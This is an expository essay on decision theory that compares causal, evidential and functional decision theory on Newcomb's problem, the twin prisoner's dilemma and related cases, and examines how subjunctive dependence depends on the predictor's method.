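# Subjunctive dependence in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma: what must be specified before a decision theory gives a verdict

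## The two problems and the three decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. Its several competing versions agree in ordinary cases but disagree when someone else's behaviour matches the agent's act without being caused by it. The two best-known cases are the twin prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in a 1969 paper.

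For decades the dispute was mainly between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) added a third, functional decision theory (FDT), and argued that agents who follow it end up richer than those who follow CDT or EDT. The payoffs below come from that paper, which treats dollars as utility, so attitudes to risk play no part.

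### The two problems

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who got 99% of similar past predictions right has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B.

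| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and her psychological twin each choose to cooperate or defect. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason the same way from the same considerations.

| Agent's payoff | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
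|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two payoff tables have the same numbers in every cell, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the twin dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player. However, the statement of Newcomb's problem includes the predictor's success rate, while the statement of the twin dilemma includes only a remark about how the two people think.

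### Dominance against expected value

One act dominates another when it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing. If box B is full, the two-boxer gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Defecting dominates cooperating by the same $1,000, whatever the twin does. The dominance argument uses no probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy.

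The expected-value argument weighs each outcome by how likely it is, given the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The match rate, r, is the frequency with which the prediction agrees with the act. One-boxing pays more on average when r × 1,000,000 > (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000, or r > 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If a twin always does what the agent does, an agent who cooperates gets $1,000,000 and one who defects gets $1,000.

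Both arguments persuade people. Nozick reviewed the letters that *Scientific American* readers sent in, and his comments make up most of Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four thought that such a predictor could not exist without contradiction, and five proposed to cheat.

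The two arguments conflict because they treat the columns of the table differently. Dominance reasoning holds the column fixed and compares the acts within it, while the expected-value sum gives the columns new weights for each row. Neither method is right in every case. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student notices that, whether she passes or fails her exam, she will have had more fun if she didn't study. Not studying dominates in her table, but the reasoning is bad because studying makes passing more likely. With a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, and with the textbook's utilities for the four outcomes, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

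So dominance reasoning needs states that are independent of the acts, but this independence can be causal or probabilistic. Whether box B is full is causally independent of the agent's act, because the predictor has already acted. It is not probabilistically independent, because the act is good evidence about the prediction. The same textbook derives the two older theories from this distinction. Requiring probabilistic independence leads to EDT, and requiring causal independence leads to CDT.

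Nozick made the point with a second table for the same problem, whose columns are "she predicts correctly" and "she predicts incorrectly". Taking both boxes pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, while taking one pays $1,000,000 and $0. Neither act is better in both columns, so neither dominates. The new states can be probabilistically independent of the act, which suits the evidential theorist. But they depend causally on the act, because once the prediction is in place, the act determines whether it was correct. A causal theorist therefore rejects this table for the same reason that everybody rejects the student's.

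One-boxers also point to the record, in which most people who took one box left with a million and most who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply with a case from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, in which a friend who helped prepare the boxes knows what is in them and signals which choice would get the agent more money. The friend signals "both" whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent knows this advice before seeing it, so two-boxers see no reason not to follow it. Some two-boxers think that dominance is the wrong foundation for their view. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and defend two-boxing from a different principle, which ties rational choice to guidance and to the maximization of actual value.

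### Three readings of "if I did a"

An agent who follows CDT chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. An agent who follows EDT chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that she performs it, using ordinary conditional probability. Informally, she does what she would be happiest to learn she had done. FDT uses the notion of a decision function, which maps an agent's situation to her act and is treated as a mathematical object that several physical systems can compute, much as two calculators can compute the same sum. An agent who follows FDT chooses the output of her decision function that would have the best expected results, taking into account everywhere that output matters.

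In the twin dilemma, the CDT agent reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice and that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The EDT agent reasons that her own cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. The FDT agent reasons that both players are going through the same train of thought, so it should end in cooperation, which is better for both than mutual defection.

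Yudkowsky and Soares put all three theories into one formula, adapted from Gibbard and Harper:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

Here a is an act, x is whatever the agent has observed, and U(o) is how much she values the outcome o. The hooked arrow is the part in dispute. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical case where she does a. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, started from the same idea, that a person weighing a decision should ask of each act what would happen if she performed it. The three theories differ in how they build that hypothetical:

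- EDT: P(o | Act = a, Observation = x)
- CDT: P(o | do(Act = a), Observation = x)
- FDT: P(o | do(F(x) = a)), where F(x) is the output of the agent's decision function on the input x

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention. In the FDT line, the observation also becomes the input to the function instead of something the agent conditions on.

Other formulations of CDT don't use Pearl's operator. Stalnaker proposed using the probability of the conditional "if she did a, then this state would obtain". Lewis averaged over complete hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's present acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions give equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions, and all of them recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

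### Conditioning and intervening

A small causal graph makes the difference between the bar and the "do" concrete. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that some disposition of the agent leads both to her act and to the prediction:

```
Disposition → Act → Payoff
Disposition → Prediction → Box B → Payoff
```

Suppose also that she starts out 50% confident that she has the one-boxing disposition. Then she is 50% confident that box B is full.

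An agent who conditions on one-boxing treats the act as evidence. She infers back from Act to Disposition, then forward along the other branch to Box B. Her probability that the box is full rises to 0.99, which gives one-boxing an expected value of $990,000. The same reasoning gives two-boxing $11,000.

A causal decision theory (CDT) agent evaluates one-boxing by intervening on her act. She deletes the arrow into Act, sets Act to "one box", and recomputes only what lies downstream. Disposition, Prediction and Box B keep the probabilities they had. If the starting probability that Box B is full is 0.5, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. Any other starting probability would change both figures but leave the gap at $1,000. A CDT agent who knows she follows CDT will start with a probability near 0.01 that Box B is full, so she expects about $11,000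 from two-boxing and still takes both boxes.

Statisticians know this contrast from studies of treatments. In the notation of Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, E(U | A = a) is the average utility among people who in fact do a, and E(U(a)) is the average if an outside intervention made everyone do a. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that an EDT agent could in principle estimate the first by watching similar people face the problem and recording what they did and what they got. A CDT agent would want a randomised trial to estimate the second. The experimenter would have to assign the acts from outside the system so that the predictor could not foresee them.

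FDT replaces the Disposition node with a node for the output of the agent's decision function. The agent intervenes on this node, which is above the fork, so the change affects both branches. The values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as for EDT. The two theories can differ on other graphs, because intervening on the function's output affects only what is downstream of it, whereas conditioning on the act changes the probability of everything correlated with the act, whatever the reason for the correlation.

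In the twin dilemma, choosing the agent's policy as the node to intervene on still leaves two possible interventions, which give different verdicts. MacDermott and colleagues describe two players who run identical source code, which compiles into a policy for each of them. In the first intervention, somebody tampers with the physical result of compiling the agent's copy, so the twin's policy stays the same and defection is better. In the second, the code itself compiles differently everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too and cooperation is better. They call the first model physical and the second logical-causal, and FDT requires the second.

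### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem, which they take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, to show that FDT and EDT can disagree. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion causes people both to love smoking and, 99% of the time, to develop a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke, but she cannot observe whether she has the lesion.

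Almost everything in Newcomb's problem carries over to the smoking lesion problem under new names. Two-boxing becomes smoking, the disposition becomes the lesion, and the empty box becomes death. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the EDT agent calculates the same expected values as before, $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for refraining, so she refrains. The CDT agent's causal graph also stays the same. Her act does not affect the cancer, so she smokes and gains $1,000.

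The FDT agent needs a different graph for the smoking case than for Newcomb's problem. The predictor reasoned about what her decision function would output, but no such reasoning produced the lesion. Her graph for the smoking case therefore has an arrow from the function to her act but none from the function to the cancer, so she smokes, although she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for the relation that the smoking case lacks. In Newcomb's problem, it means roughly that the predictor would have behaved differently if the function's output had been different.

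They support the distinction with an argument about commitments. A CDT agent would accept a binding promise to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, because it would raise her chance of getting a million. She would refuse a binding promise not to smoke, even if it took effect before the cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her health. So even a causal theorist has to recognise some difference between the two cases, at least beforehand. The argument does not show that this difference still matters once the boxes are full, and causal theorists deny that it does.

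Nozick had used a case with the same structure in his original essay. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces an inclination toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild". But he cautioned that a clear case does not settle a similar unclear one until somebody explains why the unclear case is less clear. This caution also applies to the lesion case.

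The lesion problem is a shaky test. To fit it into their formulas, Yudkowsky and Soares had to suppose that the lesion changes the agent's desires and that she cannot tell which desires she has. They also noted that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters an EDT agent from smoking would not exist. They recommended that philosophers drop the problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) instead uses it as the first in a series of cases. The lesion first affects the desire to smoke, and then the agent's decision rule. Next comes a Newcomb problem in which the prediction is the same for every participant, and finally the standard Newcomb problem. Opponents of CDT should say at which step they begin to disagree with it. According to the paper, an FDT agent ought to smoke even when the lesion affects her decision rule, because the choices of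 other people with the same decision function make no difference to her. A functional decision theorist who takes one box must therefore find her reason for doing so in a later case.

Even if these doubts are right, the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem can have the same payoffs, probabilities and causal graph, and FDT still gives different verdicts on them. A payoff table and a match rate therefore do not determine what an FDT agent should do.

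### What the verdict depends on

A verdict depends on both the decision theory and the problem. EDT takes a probability distribution as input. CDT adds a causal graph, and FDT instead adds a graph of everything that varies with the output of the agent's decision function. Sjölander complains that writers on decision theory often under-specify their models, and the standard statements of the two problems give little detail even by that standard. Each theory needs further facts before it can give a verdict.

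- How does the predictor arrive at her prediction, and whose choices make up her 99%?
- When do two people, or a person and a model of her, compute the same decision function?
- Does the twin or the predictor's model face the same situation as the agent, with the same things in view?
- How did the agent come to be in the problem, and what did she believe before she was in it?
- If her decision function had given a different output, what else would have been different?
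- How probable must it be that the twin's act depends on that function, if the twin only resembles her?
- Which correlations should an EDT agent believe in, and what should a CDT agent count as lying outside her causal influence?

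## What subjunctive dependence means

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. The definition links the two systems only indirectly, through the function. In the twin dilemma, the agent's act and her twin's act both depend on her decision function. One could also say that the twins depend on each other, but Yudkowsky and Soares refer to the function to simplify the explanation. They take no position on whether functions exist in some deeper sense.

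### Two sums, a scribe and a colour

Suppose two calculators are adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, although neither calculator affects the other. She can't be certain, because she may have misread the display, or a cosmic ray may have hit a circuit. Yudkowsky and Soares think such errors weaken the dependence without removing it, and they say the same of a predictor whose model of the agent is imperfect. The calculators may differ in design, so long as both add correctly.

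Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, so a common cause could explain their agreement. To rule this out, Yudkowsky and Soares move one calculator to the other side of the universe, where aliens discovered arithmetic for themselves. The displays would still agree, and it would be odd to call the explanation causal. Two species could likewise arrive at the same decision theory independently, so a twin need not be a copy of the agent or have the same origin.

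Yudkowsky and Soares's next example is a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down what it displays. If the display were different, she would write something different, so her writing depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. They conclude that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

The scribe doesn't fit the one-sentence definition very well, though. She isn't adding 6288 and 1048, and may not know how to add. She counts as a case of dependence because she would have written something different if the display had been different. Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, covers such cases by describing two decision processes that "involve" the same calculation, which can happen because one person works out an answer and tells it to another. FDT needs this broader, conditional sense. Box B computes nothing, but an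 FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind only because the contents of box B would have been different if her decision function had a different output.

Finally, suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is a calculator in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to show that statistical correlation does not entail subjunctive dependence.

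This is an easy case because the match is a coincidence. The correlation in the smoking lesion problem is reliable and has an explanation, so a closer analogy would be a factory that paints calculators in batches. If both calculators came from the same batch, the colour of one would be good evidence about the colour of the other. Buying a green calculator in Paris would still not change the colour of the one in Tokyo, but if the factory had used green paint that day, both would be green. Whether the two colours would have changed together depends on which event we imagine going differently. For an FDT agent, that event is always the output of her decision function.

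### The act and the function

CDT and FDT agents both evaluate an option by supposing that one thing is different and working out what else would be different as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares use the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens to describe how the two agents differ. If the word "box" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type. The agent's act in her room is a token. A CDT agent supposes that this token is different and leaves the twin's act and the prediction as they were. An FDT agent supposes that the type is different, so every token of it changes.

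This gives functional decision theorists a reply to the dominance argument for two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare changing the act while holding the prediction fixed to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. If the agent instead holds fixed the match between prediction and act, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. Each theory therefore has its own version of dominance, and none is a neutral test. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that only the causal version matters. The reply removes an independent argument for two-boxing without supplying one for one-boxing.

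In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) give FDT the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." An FDT agent decides which act to perform by considering different outputs of the algorithm she already has. Levinstein and Soares make clear in a note that the slogan is not advice to pick a better algorithm.

Stephen Casper takes the other view in *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks decision theory is about what source code an agent should run, and that FDT results from using CDT to choose the code. A reply below his post objects that the agent's code is fixed and that she only determines what it outputs. The difference matters when somebody rewards the code itself. Suppose a mind reader rewards only agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and do so for that reason. An agent who could select her code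 would want the alphabetical rule, but one who can only determine the output of her present code cannot earn the reward, even if she picks the same option.

### The procedure, step by step

An agent who follows FDT starts with a probability distribution and a graph of what varies with what. Both cover mathematical facts as well as physical ones. The graph could have a node for the sum 6288 + 1048, for example, with most of the probability on 7336. It must have a node for the output of the agent's own decision function, given what she has observed. She then takes these steps:

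1. She sets that node to one of the acts open to her.
2. She follows the arrows that lead out of the node and recomputes everything they reach.
3. She leaves every other probability as it was.
4. She calculates the expected payoff in the resulting hypothetical case.
5. She does the same for each of the other acts and then performs the act with the highest payoff.

She needs only a name for the output, so she can reason about her decision before she knows what it will be, much as someone can discuss the millionth digit of pi without knowing what it is. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a program can contain an accurate description of itself, which follows from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938.

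In the twin dilemma, the function's output goes above both acts:

```
Function's output → Agent's act → Payoff
Function's output → Twin's act → Payoff
```

If the agent sets the output to "cooperate", both players cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. She never considers the two cells of the payoff table in which the players act differently, because no setting of the node produces them.

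The graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape:

```
Function's output → Act → Payoff
Function's output → Prediction → Box B → Payoff
```

Here the act always follows the output, and the prediction follows it 99% of the time. The expected payoffs are therefore the usual $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an objection. An agent who knows that she follows FDT is almost certain that she will take one box, so she is about 99% sure that box B is full. Why doesn't she take the extra $1,000? They answer that she evaluates two-boxing by asking what would be true if her function's output were "both boxes", rather than by using her present belief about the box. In that case, the box is probably empty. She doesn't have to believe that any signal travels back in time to the predictor.

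### The graph as an input

If we delete the arrow from the function's output to the prediction but leave the agent 99% sure that box B is full, changing the output no longer changes that probability. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000.

| Expected payoff | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
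| Both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |

The agent has the same opinion about the box's actual contents in both columns, but she chooses differently. The same thing happens in the twin dilemma. Without the arrow to the twin's act, the probability p that the twin cooperates stays fixed. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so the FDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would.

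The agent must already know whether the arrow belongs in the graph. CDT agents also start from a graph, but Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes a more general formula for an agent who is unsure which graph is right. The formula weights each candidate graph by its probability, so she still needs a list of candidates and a probability for each.

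Two problems in *Cheating Death in Damascus* show how much the choice of graph can matter. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without psychopaths but would much rather live with them than die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Levinstein and Soares draw an arrow from her function's output to whether she is a psychopath, because they think that being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances. She reasons that she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, so she refrains.

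In a note, they mention another model of the problem, in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her actions directly. This model has no arrow from her function's output to psychopathy, so an agent who started out thinking she was very unlikely to be a psychopath would press the button. The description of the problem fits both graphs.

The other problem is Murder Lesion, which the philosopher James Joyce has discussed at length. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they miss. Hitting the despot is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. The causal theorist's graph has an arrow from the lesion to the act. A functional theorist can't simply replace the act with the decision function, because a lesion cannot change what a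 fixed function outputs on a given input. It could only change which function the agent runs, or whether her body carries out the function's output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore calls the case underspecified for FDT, although a causal theorist may regard it as complete.

In Levinstein and Soares's version, the lesion affects which of two built-in algorithms the agent is likely to have. One sometimes shoots automatically, the other sometimes refrains automatically, and the rest of the time both do whatever FDT recommends. The recommendation does not affect who has the lesion. When it controls the act, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, compared with 0 for refraining, so the FDT agent shoots. They add that other ways of filling in the details can produce different problems with different correct answers. The same caution applies to Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma,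 where they think the right graph is clear.

### "All and only"

Yudkowsky and Soares require that when an agent imagines a different act, she change "all and only" the things that depend on her function's output. They think CDT agents change too little and EDT agents too much. They set aside the question of how an agent works out the dependencies.

A blackmail problem illustrates the condition. An honest and accurate predictor has learned whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is then proof that the house has no termites.

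An FDT agent's output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 50%. If her function's output on seeing the letter is "pay", she loses $1,000,000 to termites half the time and $1,000 to the predictor the other half, an average of $500,500. If the output is "refuse", she loses $500,000 on average, so she refuses. To reach this answer, she has to let the letter vary with her output and hold the termites fixed.

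Everyone agrees that paying a stranger does not remove termites, so the condition is easy to apply here. It is less useful when people disagree about what depends on what. Suppose two agents face similar twins, but only the first believes that her twin's act depends on her decision function. She changes the twin's act in her hypotheticals, and the second agent doesn't. Each has changed all and only what she takes to depend on the output, yet the first cooperates and the second defects. The condition doesn't determine which agent is right. It also doesn't specify how to reason about a function having an output it could not have had.

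### Similar algorithms and looser readings

Two copies of a program can compute exactly the same function, but two people probably never do. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the twin runs the agent's algorithm or "a close approximation" of it. Levinstein and Soares treat it as settled that if one exact copy were to give a certain output on a certain input, the others would too. They want the outputs of approximate copies to vary together as well, but they concede that FDT needs a full theory of similarity between algorithms and that none exists. Unless the twin is an exact copy, their verdict on the twin dilemma therefore relies on a relation that nobody has defined.

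*Cheating Death in Damascus* raises a similar difficulty in its treatment of predictors. In the title problem, Death tells the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow, having already predicted which city she will be in. He might have run a copy of her algorithm, or he might just have looked her up in an appointment book. According to the paper, if Death is reliable, his decision depends on her algorithm "regardless of the means he employs".

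Later in the same paper, Levinstein and Soares discuss a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the agent has blue eyes and knows the predictor's method. Levinstein and Soares say that this prediction does not depend on her algorithm, so she should take both boxes. Yet the predictor may be right about 99% of blue-eyed people, so on their view a good record is not enough for dependence. The two verdicts are compatible only if a "reliable" predictor is one who would have predicted differently if the agent's function had given a different output. In that case, the agent can't infer dependence from reliability, because she would have to know about the dependence before she could call the predictor reliable.

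A note in *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggests that an agent can partly infer the dependencies from her conditional probabilities. This works for the eye-colour predictor if she knows her eye colour and the predictor's method, because her choice then gives her no further evidence about the prediction. But if she didn't know her eye colour, her choice would be evidence about it, and so about the prediction. She couldn't then determine whether to draw an arrow from the probability of a full box given her act by itself.

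Other writers describe the relation in more statistical terms. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has FDT agents update their beliefs about any decision functions "correlated" with their own. Casper, in *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, calls subjunctive dependence an ordinary correlation that comes from a common factor, the agent's source code. He counts a prediction as subjunctively dependent to the extent that it relies on correlations a designer could not break by choosing different code for the agent. The eye-colour predictor fails this test, since a designer could give a blue-eyed agent one-boxing code without affecting the prediction. So his definition still relies on a conditional about what would happen if the code were different.

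Some defenders of FDT go further and drop the conditional. They count two variables as subjunctively dependent if the variables are not independent across possible worlds, given whichever facts are held fixed and whatever the direction of causation. For example, if two calculators receive the same sum, and that sum differs from world to world, their displays change together.

This reading makes it hard to say how subjunctive dependence differs from correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking and cancer are not independent across possible worlds, because the lesion makes both more likely. The cancer would then subjunctively depend on the agent's choice, and an FDT agent would refrain from smoking, as an EDT agent does. The reading also loses the direction of the relation, because non-independence always holds in both directions. The scribe's writing depends on the calculator's display,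 but a slip of her pen would not change the display.

A defender could reply that the agent should compare only worlds in which the lesion is the same. Smoking and cancer are then independent, so she smokes. But if she compares only worlds in which the prediction is the same, her act and the contents of box B are independent too, so she takes both boxes. To smoke and take one box, she must hold the lesion fixed and let the prediction vary. Her reason for treating the lesion and the prediction differently would have to be that the prediction depends on her function's output and the lesion doesn't, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

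Taken literally, the looser reading also implies that nothing depends on a fixed function's output on a given input. That output is the same in every possible world, and something that never varies is independent of everything else. Defenders of this reading have to either vary the input, as they do with the calculators, or allow impossible worlds.

Looser readings are attractive because the strict definition covers so few real pairs of agents. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that FDT agents should use conditional probabilities about logical facts instead of interventions, because interventions do not ensure cooperation between agents who are similar but not identical. Such an agent would estimate how likely her twin is to cooperate given that her own function's output is "cooperate". This is close to EDT, but she conditions on a mathematical fact instead of her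 physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar evidential version of FDT but did not adopt it because they had no formal definition of probabilities conditional on a false statement about a function's output.

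## How the predictor predicts

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's 99% success rate but not her method. She might simulate the agent, look up the agent's nationality or past choices, test the agent for a gene, or paint one of the boxes the agent's favourite colour. A CDT agent doesn't need to know the method, because she can't causally influence the prediction whatever the method is. An EDT agent needs to know it only to work out what her act is evidence for. An FDT agent needs to know it because it determines whether the prediction subjunctively depends on her decision function.

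### Five methods with one success rate

William MacAskill suggested several of these methods in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his colour case, the predictor paints the transparent box green because she knows that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle not to pick up the box. In the table below, the payoffs and the 99% match rate are fixed, and the predictor relies on only one method.

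| Method | CDT | EDT | FDT | Reason for the FDT verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the agent | Both | One | One | The simulation computes her decision function, so its output varies with hers. |
| Nationality | Both | One, but both if she knows the method and her nationality | Both | She would have the same nationality whatever her function's output. |
| Past choices | Both | One, but both if she knows the method and remembers her choices | Usually both | A different output today need not go with different choices in the past. |
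| Gene | Both | One, but both if she knows the method and whether she has the gene | Both | She would have the same genes whatever her function's output. |
| Favourite colour | Both | One, but both if she knows the method and sees the green box | Both | The prediction follows from her taste in colours, which her function's output doesn't affect. |

Past choices are the hardest of these methods to classify. MacAskill lists them among the methods that involve nothing like running the agent's algorithm, but a record of a past choice can still contain that algorithm's output. Suppose the agent faced exactly the same problem last week and her decision function ignores the date. If she still uses that function, both choices are its output on the same input, and the predictor can read that output from last week's record. If she has since changed how she reasons, the record contains the output of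 a different function. The problem description must therefore specify whether her reasoning has changed, as well as that the predictor knows how she acted before.

In the nationality case, suppose Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. The predictor expects every Scot to take one box and every English person to take both, and she is right about 99 out of 100 people in each group.

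| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Scots | 99 people, $1,000,000 each | 1 person, $1,001,000 |
| 100 English people | 1 person, $0 | 99 people, $1,000 each |
| Average over all 200 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The averages in the last row match those for a predictor who simulates everyone with 99% accuracy. Within each nation, however, the person who took both boxes got $1,000 more than each person who took one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If only Scots had played, the predictor's success rate would still have been 99%, but the two-boxer would have got more than the one-boxers.

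As with the eye-colour predictor, an EDT agent who knows the method and her own nationality learns nothing more from her choice, so she too takes both boxes, and all three theories agree. They disagree about the nationality predictor only when the agent doesn't know the method or, less plausibly, her own nationality.

### MacAskill's argument from the variety of methods

MacAskill uses these cases to argue that FDT fails to deliver the verdict that made it attractive. His argument has five steps:

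1. An FDT agent lets the prediction vary with her choice only if the predictor runs her algorithm, a sufficiently similar one, or a representation of it.
2. On most ways of predicting her choice, the predictor does none of these things.
3. So in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent treats the match as a mere statistical correlation and takes both boxes.
4. The appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate FDT, and it doesn't seem to come from whether the predictor ran a simulation.
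5. So FDT has lost much of its motivation.

MacAskill considers two ways of resisting step 1. A defender of FDT could extend subjunctive dependence to predictors who run merely similar algorithms, but this doesn't help if the predictor knows only that the agent is Scottish. Or the defender could insist that the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's function even though the predictor runs nothing like it. MacAskill answers that nobody can check this claim without an account of the counterfactuals involved. Until somebody provides one, he considers FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

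Step 2 is more convincing for weak predictors than for strong ones. It is hard to think of a trait as crude as nationality that would match people's choices 99% of the time. But MacAskill points out that the predictor only has to do better than chance, and many crude methods could be right 51% of the time. An EDT agent who knows only the success rate will take one box even at 51%.

Step 3 follows only if the agent knows which method the predictor used, and in the usual statement of the problem she doesn't. An FDT agent who is unsure must weigh the possibilities. Let q be her link credence, the probability she gives to the prediction depending on her decision function, and suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time if it does. With the link, one-boxing is better by $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000. Without it, two-boxing is better by $1,000, however likely she thinks it is that box B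 is full. She therefore takes one box if

979,000q > 1,000(1 − q), or q > 1/980, which is about 0.1%.

Even if she agrees with MacAskill that most methods involve no link and sets q at only 1%, one-boxing is still better by $9,790 − $990 = $8,800. So an FDT agent takes one box in the standard problem unless she is almost certain that the predictor based the prediction on something like nationality.

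This doesn't fully answer MacAskill, because he can add the method to the description of the problem. He can also object to the agent's reason for taking one box. Most people who take one box are impressed by the predictor's record, whereas she is betting on a small chance that the predictor simulated her.

### Does every Newcomb problem call for one box?

Defenders of FDT have mostly attacked step 4. MacAskill credits the researcher Abram Demski with suggesting that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in the nationality, past-choice and colour cases. A distinction between evidential and functional Newcomb problems supports this suggestion. In an evidential problem, the agent's act is evidence about the prediction, while in a functional problem, the prediction depends on her decision function. A problem of one kind need not also be of the other.

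FDT's proponents accept that some functional Newcomb problems are not evidential. In a version with two transparent boxes, the agent sees the million before she chooses, so her act gives her no evidence about what the box contains. FDT's proponents still recommend one-boxing. We might also expect some problems to be evidential but not functional, such as one with a gene test whose result the agent doesn't know, and expect FDT agents to take both boxes in them.

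*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts two-boxing whenever the predictor doesn't simulate the agent's decision process. It dismisses the charge that FDT has drifted from its original purpose, arguing that FDT only has to give the right answer and does so with or without a simulation. That is a fair reply, but it gives no reason to think the answers are right. People who favour one-boxing because of the predictor's record will think the two-boxing answer is wrong.

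It also weakens a popular argument for FDT, that its followers get rich. If the predictor uses a gene test, and carriers and non-carriers are equally common, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. A functional decision theorist will reply that these averages mix people with different genes, and that two-boxers do better among people with the same gene. But a causal decision theorist makes the same reply about a predictor that uses a simulation: two-boxers do better among people who received the same prediction. The functional decision theorist needs subjunctive dependence to explain why it is fair to compare people with the same gene but not people with the same prediction, so the winnings can't support her theory independently of it.

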